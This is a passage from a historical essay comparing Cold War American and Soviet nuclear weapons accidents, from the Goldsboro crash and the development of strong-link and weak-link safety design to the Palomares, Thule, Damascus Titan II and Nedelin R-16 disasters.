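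Experience supported him. In a film Sandia made for internal use, an engineer recalls some thirty incidents in which such switches operated inadvertently. According to Weaver, short circuits caused some and human error others, and a bored crew member playing with the control could also operate a switch.

Those incidents show that the switch could fail, but calculating the odds at Goldsboro would also require knowing how many switches had flown without trouble and how often a disintegrating aircraft sends stray current down the right wire. Jones considered such a short circuit credible, and he was probably right, but nobody can say whether the chance was one in five or one in a thousand. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense days before the crash, later told officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. He was roughly right about the mechanism,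 but his remark is not evidence of how likely an explosion was.

The "four separate control mechanisms" that had reassured the Joint Chiefs were vulnerable to a common-cause failure. The pins, rods, timer and pressure switch all responded to a bomb leaving an aircraft and falling, so a single aircraft breakup could defeat all of them. The arm/safe switch, by contrast, needed a signal that the fall itself did not supply.

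A better version of that switch, approved in January 1960, kept even the low-voltage battery from firing while the switch was on "safe", but these two bombs did not yet have it. After Goldsboro the military took unmodified bombs of this type off deployment until technicians could change them. A few weeks later another B-52 crashed, near Yuba City in California, with modified bombs aboard, and the low-voltage battery in one of them fired anyway. Investigators suspected that a short circuit had carried the generator's pulse around the new switch.

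### The Walske criteria

For most of the 1960s, American agencies also had no common way to state how safe a bomb should be. According to Weaver, some calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion once an accident had happened, while others multiplied that by the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered one year or a weapon's lifetime.

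These differences are large. A limit of one in a million per weapon sounds strict, but if there are 10,000 weapons, the chance that at least one detonates is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1 in 100.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department to the Atomic Energy Commission, set out the Defense Department's two limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. For each weapon, the chance could be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any one accident. The second limit covers any abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash, in which a weapon need not keep working but must stay safe. American designers still use both limits. Walske also required every weapon in the stockpile to be one-point safe.

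At a risk of one in a billion each, 10,000 weapons together carry a risk of about one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The accident limit assumes that an accident has already happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. If each of the 32 official American accidents had involved one weapon that just met this limit, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000. The actual combined risk is unknown. The risk was zero in many of the early accidents because the bombs did not contain their cores, while the sealed bombs at Goldsboro predated the standard.

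The National Security Archive, summarising Brodie, describes the 1968 standard as a yearly risk of one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. For normal conditions, this agrees with Walske's letter if a weapon serves for about ten years, since a risk of one in 100,000 over ten years is about one in a million per year. It does not match the accident limit, because the yearly risk under that limit depends on how many accidents happen.

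Showing that a weapon met the limit was harder than setting it. Wolfgang notes that testing a part to a failure rate of one in a million would use up far more parts than anyone would ever build. Engineers can instead put two safety systems in series and test each to one in 1,000, but this relies on the two failing independently, an assumption that had proved false at Goldsboro.

### Enhanced nuclear detonation safety

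In 1968 Sandia set up a group to study how weapons behave in accidents, and its members soon found that much of the existing safety analysis rested on guesses. Engineers had assumed, for example, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit would disable the weapon, and had built elaborate calculations on these assumptions. Plummer and Greenwood call this a "fatal flaw" because the analysis relied on the accident to produce a safety device out of "charred insulation or melted solder".

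When the group burned and crushed real components, circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of the warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers displayed the damaged parts in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting officials.

An accident at an Indiana air base in 1964 had already shown how hard it was to design for particular accidents. A B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway and caught fire, exposing its weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Sandia's engineers stopped trying to list every possible accident and set out to design a small part of the weapon that would fail safely in any of them. William Stevens, one of those engineers, led much of this work, according to his *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). The result was enhanced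 nuclear detonation safety, or ENDS, which rests on three principles.

**Isolation** means surrounding the parts essential to a nuclear detonation with a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. A barrier with no opening would make the weapon useless, so it includes a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that lets energy through when the weapon is used intentionally but blocks it during exposure to fire, shock or stray current.

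**Incompatibility** means that the signal that opens the gate must be unlike anything an accident is likely to produce. The Mark 39's arm/safe switch needed 28 volts, the same voltage as the aircraft's power supply. A strong link needs a pattern, often of 24 events in the correct order. If each event has two possible forms, there are about 16.8 million possible patterns. Most strong links also lock after one wrong pattern, which prevents a series of stray pulses from eventually matching the right one by chance.

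**Inoperability** is meant for accidents so severe that the barrier will eventually fail. Designers make an essential part, called a weak link, deliberately fragile. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators, built from materials with a low melting point. The weapon stays safe in a fuel fire as long as the capacitor melts and becomes permanently useless before the strong link or the barrier fails, as it should.

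The order in which the parts fail matters more than the exact temperature of the fire, so engineers can make a case for safety without predicting the accident. However, the parts must be exposed to the same fire. In the first generation of these devices, the capacitor was not always next to the strong link, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could destroy the strong link first. The detonator cables were another weakness, because they had to pass through the barrier and could carry stray energy around the strong link. A later design put a strong link at the detonator, where a small explosive pellet had to rotate into place before the detonator could set off the main charge.

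### Goldsboro with a modern bomb

If bomb 1 had carried these protections, its high-voltage battery might still have fired, but a barrier would have separated that energy from the firing unit. A stray 28 volts would no longer have been enough to let it through, which would have removed the specific danger that worried Jones.

The improvement is harder to quantify. Designs typically use two strong links of different types, so that one fault is less likely to defeat both. In the first generation, one link responded to the weapon's trajectory and the other to human intent. Donnell points out that a bomb that falls from an aircraft by accident experiences essentially the same conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose. Had the Goldsboro bomb carried these links, its fall could have satisfied the trajectory link, leaving only the intent link locked. The bomb would again have depended on one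 device, though a far better one. Multiplying the two links' failure rates would therefore have overstated the bomb's safety.

The weak link would probably not have made bomb 1 any safer, because that bomb landed gently with negligible damage and did not burn. Bomb 2 shows the value of inoperability. The impact destroyed parts the bomb needed to fire, but only because of how it happened to land. Under ENDS, engineers choose in advance which part will break and test that it breaks early enough.

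New weapons began to receive ENDS in 1977, while many older ones remained in service without it for years.

### Keeping the explosive from going off

ENDS protects against an electrical signal reaching the detonators. But a fire or hard impact can also set off ordinary high explosive directly. One-point safety then prevents a significant nuclear yield, but it does not contain the plutonium. When bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, high explosive in their weapons detonated and spread radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion.

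Insensitive high explosive reduces the risk of accidental detonation without relying on a switch or signal, but its extra weight kept the military from adopting it in every warhead. A fire can still melt the core and release plutonium without a detonation, so designers also developed fire-resistant pits to contain the molten metal. A warhead can have any of these protections without the others, so a bomb with excellent strong links may still contaminate a town if it burns. Insensitive explosive can also still detonate if the firing circuit operates by mistake.

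### Soviet warheads

So few Soviet documents are available that historians cannot trace a Soviet bomb through a crash switch by switch, as Bickelman did for Goldsboro. The public record does not show when Soviet designers made their warheads one-point safe, what numerical limits they worked to, or whether they developed anything like strong and weak links.

McNamara suggested in January 1963 that the Soviet Union was probably spending less than the United States to prevent accidental missile launches. The meeting notes that Wellerstein quotes contain no evidence for this, and the remark did not address warhead design. McNamara then described two American crashes that had nearly caused nuclear explosions, so higher spending had not made American bombs safe.

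Soviet storage practices offer only indirect evidence of how safe the warheads were from accidental detonation. Early weapons had to be assembled before use, which probably gave some of the same protection as the separate cores in American weapons. Keeping warheads in bunkers exposed them to fewer accidents, but it is not evidence of how a Soviet warhead would have behaved in one.

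## Bombers on alert, submarines at sea and warheads in storage

A safer warhead makes a crash less likely to end in a nuclear explosion, but it does nothing to prevent the crash. That depends on what crews do with the weapons every day. As a rough rule,

expected accidents = hours of risky handling × accidents per hour.

A country can reduce nuclear weapons accidents by handling its weapons more carefully or less often. In the 1960s the United States kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, while the Soviet Union apparently never did. Both countries sent nuclear weapons to sea, where the Soviet Union had worse losses.

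### Why SAC kept bombers in the air

General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, wanted some bombers always airborne as insurance for when Soviet missiles could reach the bombers' bases. Burr (2010) adds that Power expected airborne alert to strengthen American diplomacy, because SAC could expand a small operation in a crisis. Airborne alert also suited a pre-emptive attack, since the bombers would already be closer to their targets.

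In a 1960 briefing, Air Force officers forecast that the Soviet Union would have 125 ICBMs by 1961 and 288 by 1962. According to Burr, the actual numbers were 16 and 56.

SAC tested airborne alert from September to December 1958 at Loring Air Force Base in Maine. John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to confine the test to that one base, so that a crash on take-off or landing could contaminate only one place. A B-52 had already caught fire at Loring in June, and another crashed near the base in early September. President Eisenhower did not let the bombers carry nuclear weapons until mid-October.

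Strategic Air Command began routine patrols, code-named Chrome Dome, in 1961. It kept up to 12 armed bombers in the air at any time, according to the Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. Each bomber typically carried four B28 hydrogen bombs or two larger ones. The main routes ran over Greenland, across Spain into the Mediterranean, and from Alaska over the Pacific towards Japan. The flights lasted about a day, so the crews refueled in mid-air.

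The airborne alert peaked during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Air Force Global Strike Command, SAC's modern successor, counts 75 B-52 flights a day, while American Heritage says the number of bombers in the air rose from 12 to 66. These figures are consistent if each flight lasted about 21 hours. SAC had about 1,300 bombers, so the share in the air was nearer 5 per cent than the 20 per cent or so that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote of, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*.

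### Palomares, January 1966

A B-52 and its tanker collided during a routine refuelling over southern Spain, and both crashed near the village of Palomares. Four of the eleven crew members survived. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs. Searchers recovered one on land. The high explosive in two others detonated when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over fields and crops. The fourth fell into the sea, and the Navy did not recover it until 7 April.

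Clean-up crews shipped about 1,400 tons of lightly contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. Stevens calls the accident the first to cause widespread contamination. Because it happened abroad, American and Spanish officials had to negotiate how much plutonium could stay in the ground.

The accident prompted the Air Force to set up a review panel under the physicist Edward Teller. Its main recommendation was to consider a mechanical safety device inside the weapon to further reduce the risk of a nuclear explosion. It also asked for crash locators and better instruments for detecting plutonium. The Air Force's own programme to develop such an instrument apparently failed, and an instrument funded by the Atomic Energy Commission became the national standard.

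SAC cut back the patrols after Palomares. The official reason, as Stevens heard it, was that they were expensive and less necessary now that land- and submarine-based missiles had taken over the most urgent targets.

### Thule, January 1968

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of the B-52 that was watching the warning radar at Thule Air Base in Greenland. According to PS Audio's *Command and Control*, an essay on an audio company's website, rubber cushions caught fire after blocking a vent that was blowing hot engine air into the cabin. The crew tried to reach Thule's runway, but the aircraft lost power and they had to bail out. Six ejected safely, but a seventh man, who had no ejection seat, died.

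The bomber hit the sea ice about seven miles west of the base. The high explosive in all four bombs detonated and spread plutonium across the ice. Over four months, crews collected contaminated ice, snow, water and debris and sent it to the United States. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, the crews could not account for the secondary stage of one bomb.

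Denmark prohibited nuclear weapons on its territory, which included Greenland. American officials had never asked permission for the armed flights because they thought a 1951 defence agreement and a 1958 understanding with the Danish prime minister allowed them. Burr recounts that Danish officials gradually learned what the bombers carried but chose not to make an issue of it.

The crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish election. The US embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had "diverted" to Thule, and this became the official story. The bomber had diverted to attempt a landing, but the story hid the fact that its regular task was to circle over the base. The elected governments of the United States and Denmark had kept the flights from the Danish public for most of a decade.

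### Could the crash have looked like an attack?

Sagan's best-known argument about Thule concerns what would have happened if the bomber had crashed on the base. Geoffrey Forden, a weapons analyst, summarises it in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

The radar covered an important route for Soviet missiles, so Soviet planners had good reason to destroy it before the main attack, perhaps with a short-range missile from a submarine. If Thule stopped reporting, SAC would need to know whether the radar had been destroyed or a communications line had failed. When the mission began, no satellites could detect a nuclear explosion, so SAC would radio the bomber and ask what its crew could see.

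A crash on the base could have cut off contact with both the radar and the bomber, as a surprise attack might. This common-cause failure was more likely than it would have been by chance, because a crew in trouble over Thule would naturally head for the runway there, as this crew did.

A system of sensors that reported nuclear explosions provided a third source of information. Wentworth repeats a story from a friend who worked at Thule that the bomber narrowly missed a building housing the system's cable. A near miss is hard to reconcile with a crash seven miles away, though the aircraft may have passed low over the base first.

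The argument is a sound criticism of the design, but it does not show that war was close in 1968. All four bombs' explosives detonated without a nuclear yield, so a crash on the base would most likely have started a fire and cut off contact with the base without triggering a report of a nuclear explosion. SAC would also have had no sign of an attack anywhere else. Several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone ordered a launch. The same crash would have been far more dangerous in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

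SAC also did not need the bombs to watch the radar at Thule. In December 1969 it was still flying the watch, but with no nuclear weapons aboard and on a route that avoided Greenland's airspace.

### Why the patrols ended

SAC ordered the weapons off its airborne alert aircraft the day after the crash. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) credit the accidents with ending the practice, while Stevens emphasises cost and the growth of the missile force in explaining the earlier cutback. The two explanations are compatible, since missiles had already made the patrols less valuable when the Thule crash made them politically intolerable. But the strategic balance did not suddenly change on 21 January, so the crash must explain the timing.

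The decision to end airborne alert still came late. Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) points out that it took seven years from the near-detonation at Goldsboro. Keeping armed bombers on the runway had been an alternative since the late 1950s, when warning radars began to give 15 minutes or more to get them off the ground. SAC relied on ground alert until September 1991.

### How dangerous was an hour of airborne alert?

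Twelve bombers flying around the clock spend

12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 hours

in the air each year. Chrome Dome lasted a little over six years, or about 650,000 hours at that level, and two of its bombers crashed with their weapons, at Palomares and Thule. That is one crash per 325,000 hours, or about one every three years.

The estimate is very rough. Twelve was a maximum, and SAC flew less after Palomares, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher. Two crashes are also too few to measure a rate well: they would be statistically compatible with anything from one crash per 90,000 hours to one per 2.7 million. Another B-52 with two bombs aboard broke up near Cumberland, Maryland, in January 1964, and counting it would raise the estimate by half. (At that crash, according to Stevens, the Air Force team wanted to move the broken bombs quickly with heavy equipment to limit press coverage,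 until Sandia's specialist objected.)

Even so, if SAC had expanded the alert as Power proposed and kept 66 bombers in the air continuously, the same rate would have produced nearly two crashes a year.

### Soviet warheads in storage

Soviet bombers have no comparable accident record because, as far as anyone outside Russia knows, they never flew armed patrols. Podvig finds no indication that they ever took off with nuclear weapons except for tests. A crash on a training flight could have killed the crew but would not have involved a nuclear warhead.

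The 12th GUMO kept warheads in storage. After an order to use them, its staff would have had to move them from storage to a designated point and load them onto aircraft or fit them to missiles. The early long-range missiles stood on duty without warheads. This changed in the second half of the 1960s, when missiles in underground silos could stay ready for long periods. Specialists installed the warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fully fueled, then handed the armed missile to its crew. In the 1970s, when engineers left some old missiles in their silos to see how long they would last, the warheads were removed first.

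Soviet planners could do this partly because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, with time to prepare, whereas SAC feared an attack without warning. The Communist Party's distrust of military officers may also have played a part, but the difference in expectations is enough to explain why the United States wanted bombers in the air and the Soviet Union did not.

The known exception came in November 1955, when a Tu-16 bomber took off to test a new hydrogen bomb, the RDS-37, but bad weather forced the crew to abandon the test and land with the bomb aboard. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which Podvig runs, says this "almost gave everyone involved in the test a heart attack." American crews on airborne alert landed with live hydrogen bombs every day, but the project says this may have been the only such landing in Soviet history.

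Soviet bombers almost certainly had fewer nuclear weapons accidents than American bombers, although the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, introducing a list of mostly American mishaps, assumes that there were "no doubt" as many mishaps on the Soviet side. But the short list of Soviet bomber accidents is not evidence of skill. If Soviet crews had flown armed bombers for 1,000 hours a year and crashed ten times as often per hour as the Americans, they would still have had only about one crash every 32 years.

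Choosing not to do something dangerous is still a safety measure, whatever the motive, and it works even if crews are careless and warheads are badly designed. Sagan recommended something similar after the Cold War in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Waltz. He urged both countries to keep very small arsenals and to store weapon components apart from the missiles and aircraft.

Storing warheads also carries risks. Soviet units moved very large numbers of them between storage sites, mostly by rail. Podvig knows of no accident involving the shorter-range weapons that made up much of this traffic. Thousands of these weapons returned to Russia from abroad and from the other former Soviet republics amid the Soviet collapse, apparently without incident, though he allows that some incidents may have gone unreported. The most dangerous work would have come in a crisis, when crews would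 have had to move and load weapons in a hurry. A good peacetime record is weak evidence of how safely they would have done it.

### Weapons at sea

Ships and submarines could not keep their warheads in storage on land, so the navy was the part of the Soviet forces most exposed to accidents. Podvig describes accidents on nuclear-armed submarines as "rather frequent", because the patrols were continuous and the work was dangerous. Three submarines sank with a total of 25 nuclear weapons aboard.

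He does not name the submarines, but they are most likely K-129, which sank in the North Pacific in 1968; K-219, which sank in the Atlantic in 1986 after a propellant leak; and Komsomolets, which sank in the Norwegian Sea in 1989. K-129 carried three ballistic missiles, and K-219 had tubes for sixteen. One warhead per missile, plus two nuclear torpedoes on each of the three boats, would total 25.

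Other counts are possible because K-219's type of missile came in versions with one warhead or several, and some accounts say that K-8, which sank in the Bay of Biscay in 1970, carried nuclear torpedoes. *Broken Arrow Nuclear Weapon Accidents* gives an estimate of more than 50 warheads lost at sea, but that figure includes losses from aircraft as well as ships, and from all countries. Multiple warheads on K-219 could account for much of the difference.

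The figure of 25 also has less support than it seems to, because Podvig took it from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010), so the two sources provide only one count. The panel adds that the lost warheads held about 0.1 tons of plutonium, or 4 kilograms each. The panel assumes the same average for Soviet test devices, so the plutonium figure is probably not independent evidence either.

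The United States also lost nuclear weapons and material at sea. The attack submarine USS Scorpion sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with two nuclear torpedoes aboard. Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* records that a B-47 bomber disappeared over the Mediterranean in March 1956 with two capsules of nuclear material. The plane carried no bombs, so a nuclear explosion was impossible.

Some of the worst accidents happened in port. At Vilyuchinsk, on the Kamchatka Peninsula, a crew was loading an armed R-29 missile onto a submarine when someone accidentally damaged the missile's fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded, throwing its warhead into the bay, where searchers later found it undamaged. Podvig's paper dates the accident to September 1977, but his project's website dates it to September 1976. The paper cites a published account, so 1977 is probably right.

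The Russian Nuclear Forces Project has also collected oral accounts that it could not document. In one, a crew loading a surface ship accidentally launched a torpedo or cruise missile, which landed harmlessly on the far side of the bay. Weapons spend little time being loaded, but the risk per hour is high, so counting only days on patrol would miss much of the danger.

Differences in exposure explain the bomber record well but the submarine record less easily. The US Navy also kept ballistic missile submarines on continuous patrol for decades and never lost one. The Soviet Navy lost at least two, K-129 and K-219. Unless Soviet missile submarines spent far more time at sea, their risk per hour was probably higher. One likely reason is that their missiles used liquid fuel, which could leak, burn or explode inside the hull, while American submarines carried solid-fuel missiles.

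## Liquid-fuelled missiles: Damascus and the Soviet explosions

Both countries also kept nuclear-armed, liquid-fuelled missiles on land, ready to launch. The missiles used similar fuels, so their accidents allow a closer comparison of the two countries than bomber accidents do. The explosion at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 is among the best documented accidents of the Cold War. The only Soviet accident documented in nearly as much detail is a 1960 explosion at a test range.

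### Fuel that ignites on contact

A rocket carries its own oxidizer, a chemical that lets the fuel burn without air. The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, used liquid oxygen, which crews could not store in the missile. They had to fuel it just before launch, leaving it open to attack while they worked. Engineers in both countries therefore turned to liquids that could stay in the tanks and ignited on contact with each other. The American Titan II could launch in under a minute, compared with up to twenty minutes for earlier missiles, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missiles*. The Soviet R-16 could stay fuelled for only a few days because its nitric acid oxidizer corroded the seals, according to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*.

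The Titan II's fuel and oxidizer made maintenance dangerous because they would burn without a spark if leaks brought them together. Each missile held about 85,000 pounds of fuel and 163,000 pounds of oxidizer, which boils at about 70°F and turns to nitric acid in the lungs. The tanks also needed internal pressure to support the weight above them, so a leaking missile could collapse.

Solid fuel removed most of these hazards. In December 1964 a small rocket fired by accident in a Minuteman silo in South Dakota and the warhead fell about 75 feet, but the missile did not explode. By contrast, in 1960 a burst helium tank ruptured the fuel tanks of a liquid-fuelled BOMARC air defence missile in New Jersey, and the fire destroyed its warhead. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes both accidents.

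### The Titan II before Damascus

From 1963 the Air Force kept 54 Titan IIs in silos in Arkansas, Kansas and Arizona. Each carried a nine-megaton warhead, the most powerful on any American missile.

The deadliest accident came in August 1965 near Searcy, Arkansas, where contractors were modifying a silo. The Air Force had removed the warhead but left in place the fuelled missile that later exploded at Damascus. A welder's rod ruptured a hydraulic line, the spray caught fire, and 53 of the 55 men in the silo died, nearly all from lack of oxygen. A power failure also stopped the cooling, and the silo reached 80°F before the temperature began to fall. Investigators blamed human error and also cited poor ventilation and the lack of other exits, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)*.

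In January 1978 oxidizer leaked from the Damascus silo and formed a toxic cloud 3,000 feet long that drifted across a highway. That August another leak killed two airmen near Rock, Kansas. In September 1979, after at least six accidents in Kansas in a year, the state's senator Bob Dole called for the Titan II missiles to be removed. His office noted in *U.S. Should Remove Hazardous Titan II Missiles, Dole Says* (1979) that the missiles were already well past their life expectancy of ten years.

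Dole asked the Senate Armed Services Committee for hearings in October 1979 and April 1980, but his requests went to the committee's staff. In May 1980 the Air Force and the Titan II's contractors finished a study that rated the missile's condition as "good". Dole's office complained in *Secretary Brown's Call for Investigation a 'Half-Step'* (1980) that the only change they sought was incentive pay for the men who handled the fuel. On 16 September, two days before the accident at Damascus began, Dole and Senator David Pryor of Arkansas persuaded the Senate to require leak alarms at the silos, according to *Titan II Accident in Arkansas Underscores Need for Re-evaluation of System* (1980), another release from Dole's office.

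The Titan II was still deployed partly because officials hoped to trade it for Soviet heavy missiles in arms talks. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, gives this account in the documentary *Command and Control*, based on Schlosser's 2013 book, and says the missile was "therefore available for an accident".

### Damascus, 18–19 September 1980

David Powell, a 21-year-old mechanic, had been on duty for about eleven and a half hours when he and Jeffrey Plumb went into the silo to restore pressure in an oxidizer tank. A recent change to the checklist required a torque wrench, but Powell had left it in the truck. He used a ratchet instead, as he had for three years. The socket would not lock onto the ratchet. At about 6.30 p.m. the eight-pound socket fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured the missile's first-stage fuel tank.

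Powell reported a milky white cloud over the radio but avoided the word "fuel" because he did not want to alarm the launch crew. In the control centre, the crew saw falling pressures and a burst of warning lights that made no sense together. They ran the fuel and oxidizer checklists, but none of these covered a hole in the tank. About half an hour passed before they learned about the socket. Sprays released 100,000 gallons of water into the silo, but the vapour kept building up.

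Colonel John Moser, the local wing commander, set up a conference call with Titan experts. He had been in the job for about three months and had no earlier experience with the missile. The fuel tank might collapse as it emptied, or heat might burst the oxidizer tank above it. Either would probably destroy the missile, and Moser had nobody on call who knew what would then happen to the warhead.

By 9 p.m. the launch crew had left. Two of its four members, Lieutenant Allan Childers and Rodney Holder, had wanted to stay because leaving meant losing access to the instruments and door controls. About an hour later, security police began evacuating nearby residents.

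Jeff Kennedy, an experienced mechanic who had arrived by helicopter, climbed down the escape shaft alone to read the gauges, breaking the rule against entering without a partner. About 14,000 gallons of fuel had leaked, but he thought there was still time to save the missile. By his account, SAC headquarters in Nebraska took over all decisions fifteen minutes later. General Lloyd Leavitt made the major ones. Moser remembered him as a courageous pilot who, as far as Moser knew, had no missile background.

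SAC rejected Moser's plan to open the silo door and vent the vapour because its officers feared that an explosion with the door open would throw the warhead out of the silo. Hours later they decided to send men back in to read the gauges. Kennedy wanted to use the escape shaft again, but SAC's plan was to break in through the main entrance, and a colonel told him to follow it.

Greg Devlin and Rex Hukle went first, with bolt cutters, a crowbar and thirty minutes of air. Colonel Ben Scallorn, the Air Force's leading Titan expert, recalled that their vapour meter reached the top of its scale and that Leavitt told them to continue. The Air Force gave senators a milder account, in which the pair found "limited traces of fuel vapor", according to the Congressional Record's *Tribute to U.S. Air Force Team at Titan II Missile Site* (1980).

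Kennedy and David Livingston replaced them, opened a blast door and found vapour so thick that Kennedy could not see bright lights less than ten feet away. They climbed out, but Kennedy said the team chief then ordered them to turn on an exhaust fan, and Livingston went back down. The missile exploded at 3.02 a.m.

Livingston died of his injuries that day, and 21 others were hurt. The blast threw the 740-ton silo door about 600 feet from the complex and threw the warhead into a ditch. Sagan, in The American Scholar, puts the warhead 200 yards from the silo, while the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* puts it about 100 feet from the entry gate. Both distances could be right, since they are measured from different points. The warhead's high explosive did not detonate. Bob Peurifoy, a senior Sandia engineer, flew in fearing the warhead might be armed, but learned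 that without a power source the risk of a nuclear explosion was close to zero.

SAC had a sensible reason for keeping the door shut, but shutting it did not keep the warhead in. The long wait is harder to defend, because the leak got worse and the evacuation had left nobody inside to open the doors. Kennedy and Scallorn spoke with hindsight, however, and entering earlier might have saved the missile or killed more men.

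### The R-16 explosion, October 1960

The Soviet Union's worst missile accident happened at the Tyuratam test range, now better known as Baikonur, during preparations for the first flight of the R-16, which carried no nuclear warhead. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, wanted to launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. The original target had been July 1961, according to the Soviet rocket designer Boris Chertok, cited in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*.

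Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October, and it began to leak. Then an electrical fault burst the wrong set of membranes, the seals that kept propellant out of the engine lines. The missile could now stay fuelled for no more than two days. The range commander, General Konstantin Gerchik, later said that his team had proposed draining it but that their superiors refused. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the crews had no procedure for draining the missile, and doing so would have made it unusable.

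The next day technicians worked on several tasks at once to save time. About 250 people were near the missile, and many of them should have left before fuelling. Nedelin sat within 20 metres of it, and Gerchik could not enforce the safety rules against his own superior. Witnesses said the Kremlin called Nedelin at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly.

After a series of tests, technicians had left a sequencer, which turns on the missile's systems in order, in its post-launch position. Before anyone noticed, others had connected the batteries and opened the second stage's membranes, leaving only one valve between its propellants and the engine. When an operator turned the sequencer back to zero, it opened that valve on the way, and the second-stage engine fired into the full tank below. Mikhail Yangel, the missile's chief designer, survived because he had left to smoke a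 cigarette.

The death toll is still disputed. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150, while NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* gives at least 91. The best-supported figure is RussianSpaceWeb's 92, which includes 74 people officially listed as killed at the pad, 16 who died later of their injuries, and two whose bodies searchers found afterwards.

### Rank, expertise and blame

Schedule pressure was obvious at Tyuratam but much weaker at Damascus. Powell's long shift may have contributed to his mistake, but no political deadline forced anyone to hurry, and SAC responded slowly. In both cases, senior officers overrode people who knew the equipment better. Distance does not explain this, since SAC headquarters was in another state while Nedelin was beside the missile. Moser later regretted that he had "clicked my heels like a good soldier" and carried out his orders.

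The Air Force punished Powell for dereliction of duty and reprimanded Kennedy for entering the silo alone, though it gave Kennedy a medal for heroism in May 1981. According to Sagan, citing Schlosser's book, the Air Force's inquiry concluded that nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan. Kennedy disputed this. Forty years after the accident, Knight (2020) wrote in *AMC Heritage*, a magazine of the Air Force's Air Mobility Command, that Livingston and Kennedy "were given orders" to do it, but still ended the article by advising readers to use the right tool. This treatment only partly supports Sagan's argument that organisations blame junior operators, because Moser also lost his command.

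The Soviet investigators were more lenient. Leonid Brezhnev, who led them, reportedly said, "All guilty had been punished already." Their report criticised overconfident managers and a flawed control system. This suggests the Soviet inquiry was more willing than the American one to blame the design. But Nedelin and several senior engineers were dead, which made it easier to punish nobody. One inquiry at a test range is also little evidence of how the Soviet military treated ordinary missile crews.

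### Secrecy

Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to tell the same story. Even the hospital treating the survivors had to ask repeatedly which chemicals had poisoned them. An Italian news agency reported the explosion that December, and by October 1965 the CIA had linked it to the R-16, but no account reached Soviet readers until 1989. Staff at the cosmodrome's museum regularly received orders to destroy accident records, according to an old page from Astronautix, a space history website. If that is true, some gaps in the Soviet record may be permanent.

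American officials were secretive about the Damascus accident, even though reporters were outside the gate before the explosion and the Senate debated the accident within a week. Guards assured the county sheriff that everything was under control. An Air Force colonel would neither confirm nor deny to Vice President Walter Mondale that the missile had a nuclear warhead, so Mondale had to call Brown. Local people listening to Air Force radio learned that the warhead was missing. In *The Sleeping Giant*, Anthony (2018) argues that throughout the programme officials understood the dangers but did not properly inform workers or residents.

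### Repairs on land and at sea

Openness in the United States did not lead to quick repairs. A congressional inquiry after Damascus found the Titan II essentially reliable, though it recommended better communication with local officials and a change to the "neither confirm nor deny" policy. In September 1981 the Reagan administration announced the missile's retirement, citing safety, cost and a change in strategy. The last Titan II left service in 1987, eight years after Dole called for the missile's removal.

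The Soviet R-16 investigators recommended more tests and better safety measures, but also wanted flight testing to resume in November 1960, within weeks of the disaster. The missile first flew in February 1961 and entered service in November 1961.

The Soviet military seems to have responded more thoroughly to two explosions of UR-100 missiles in 1967. The missiles were liquid-fuelled ICBMs in operational silos, and Podvig lists the explosions among accidents with nuclear-armed missiles. One explosion happened near Perm. The other happened near Krasnoyarsk on 5 August, when a missile's engines ignited in its silo, and it killed 13 people. The military then set up a system to oversee deployed ICBMs and monitor their condition continuously. An official account says no other explosions of this kind occurred, and Podvig thinks new procedures for installing and maintaining the missiles probably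 prevented further accidents.

If that account is complete, Soviet silos may have been safer than American ones. The Titan II force accumulated at most

54 missiles × 24 years = 1,296 missile-years,

with one explosion. The Soviet Union had about 1,000 UR-100s by the early 1970s, and they probably accumulated at least 10,000 missile-years. Two explosions would then mean one per 5,000 missile-years or better, about a quarter of the Titan II rate. But one American explosion is too few to establish a rate, and about six secret Soviet explosions would be enough to erase the difference.

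Liquid-fuelled missiles were harder to keep safe on submarines because, as Podvig notes, a launch tube is a less controlled environment than a silo. In October 1986 the Soviet submarine K-219 was on patrol northeast of Bermuda when seawater leaked into a missile tube and propellant exploded. The submarine sank three days later. Soviet officers blamed a collision with an American submarine, but the US Navy denied that there had been one.

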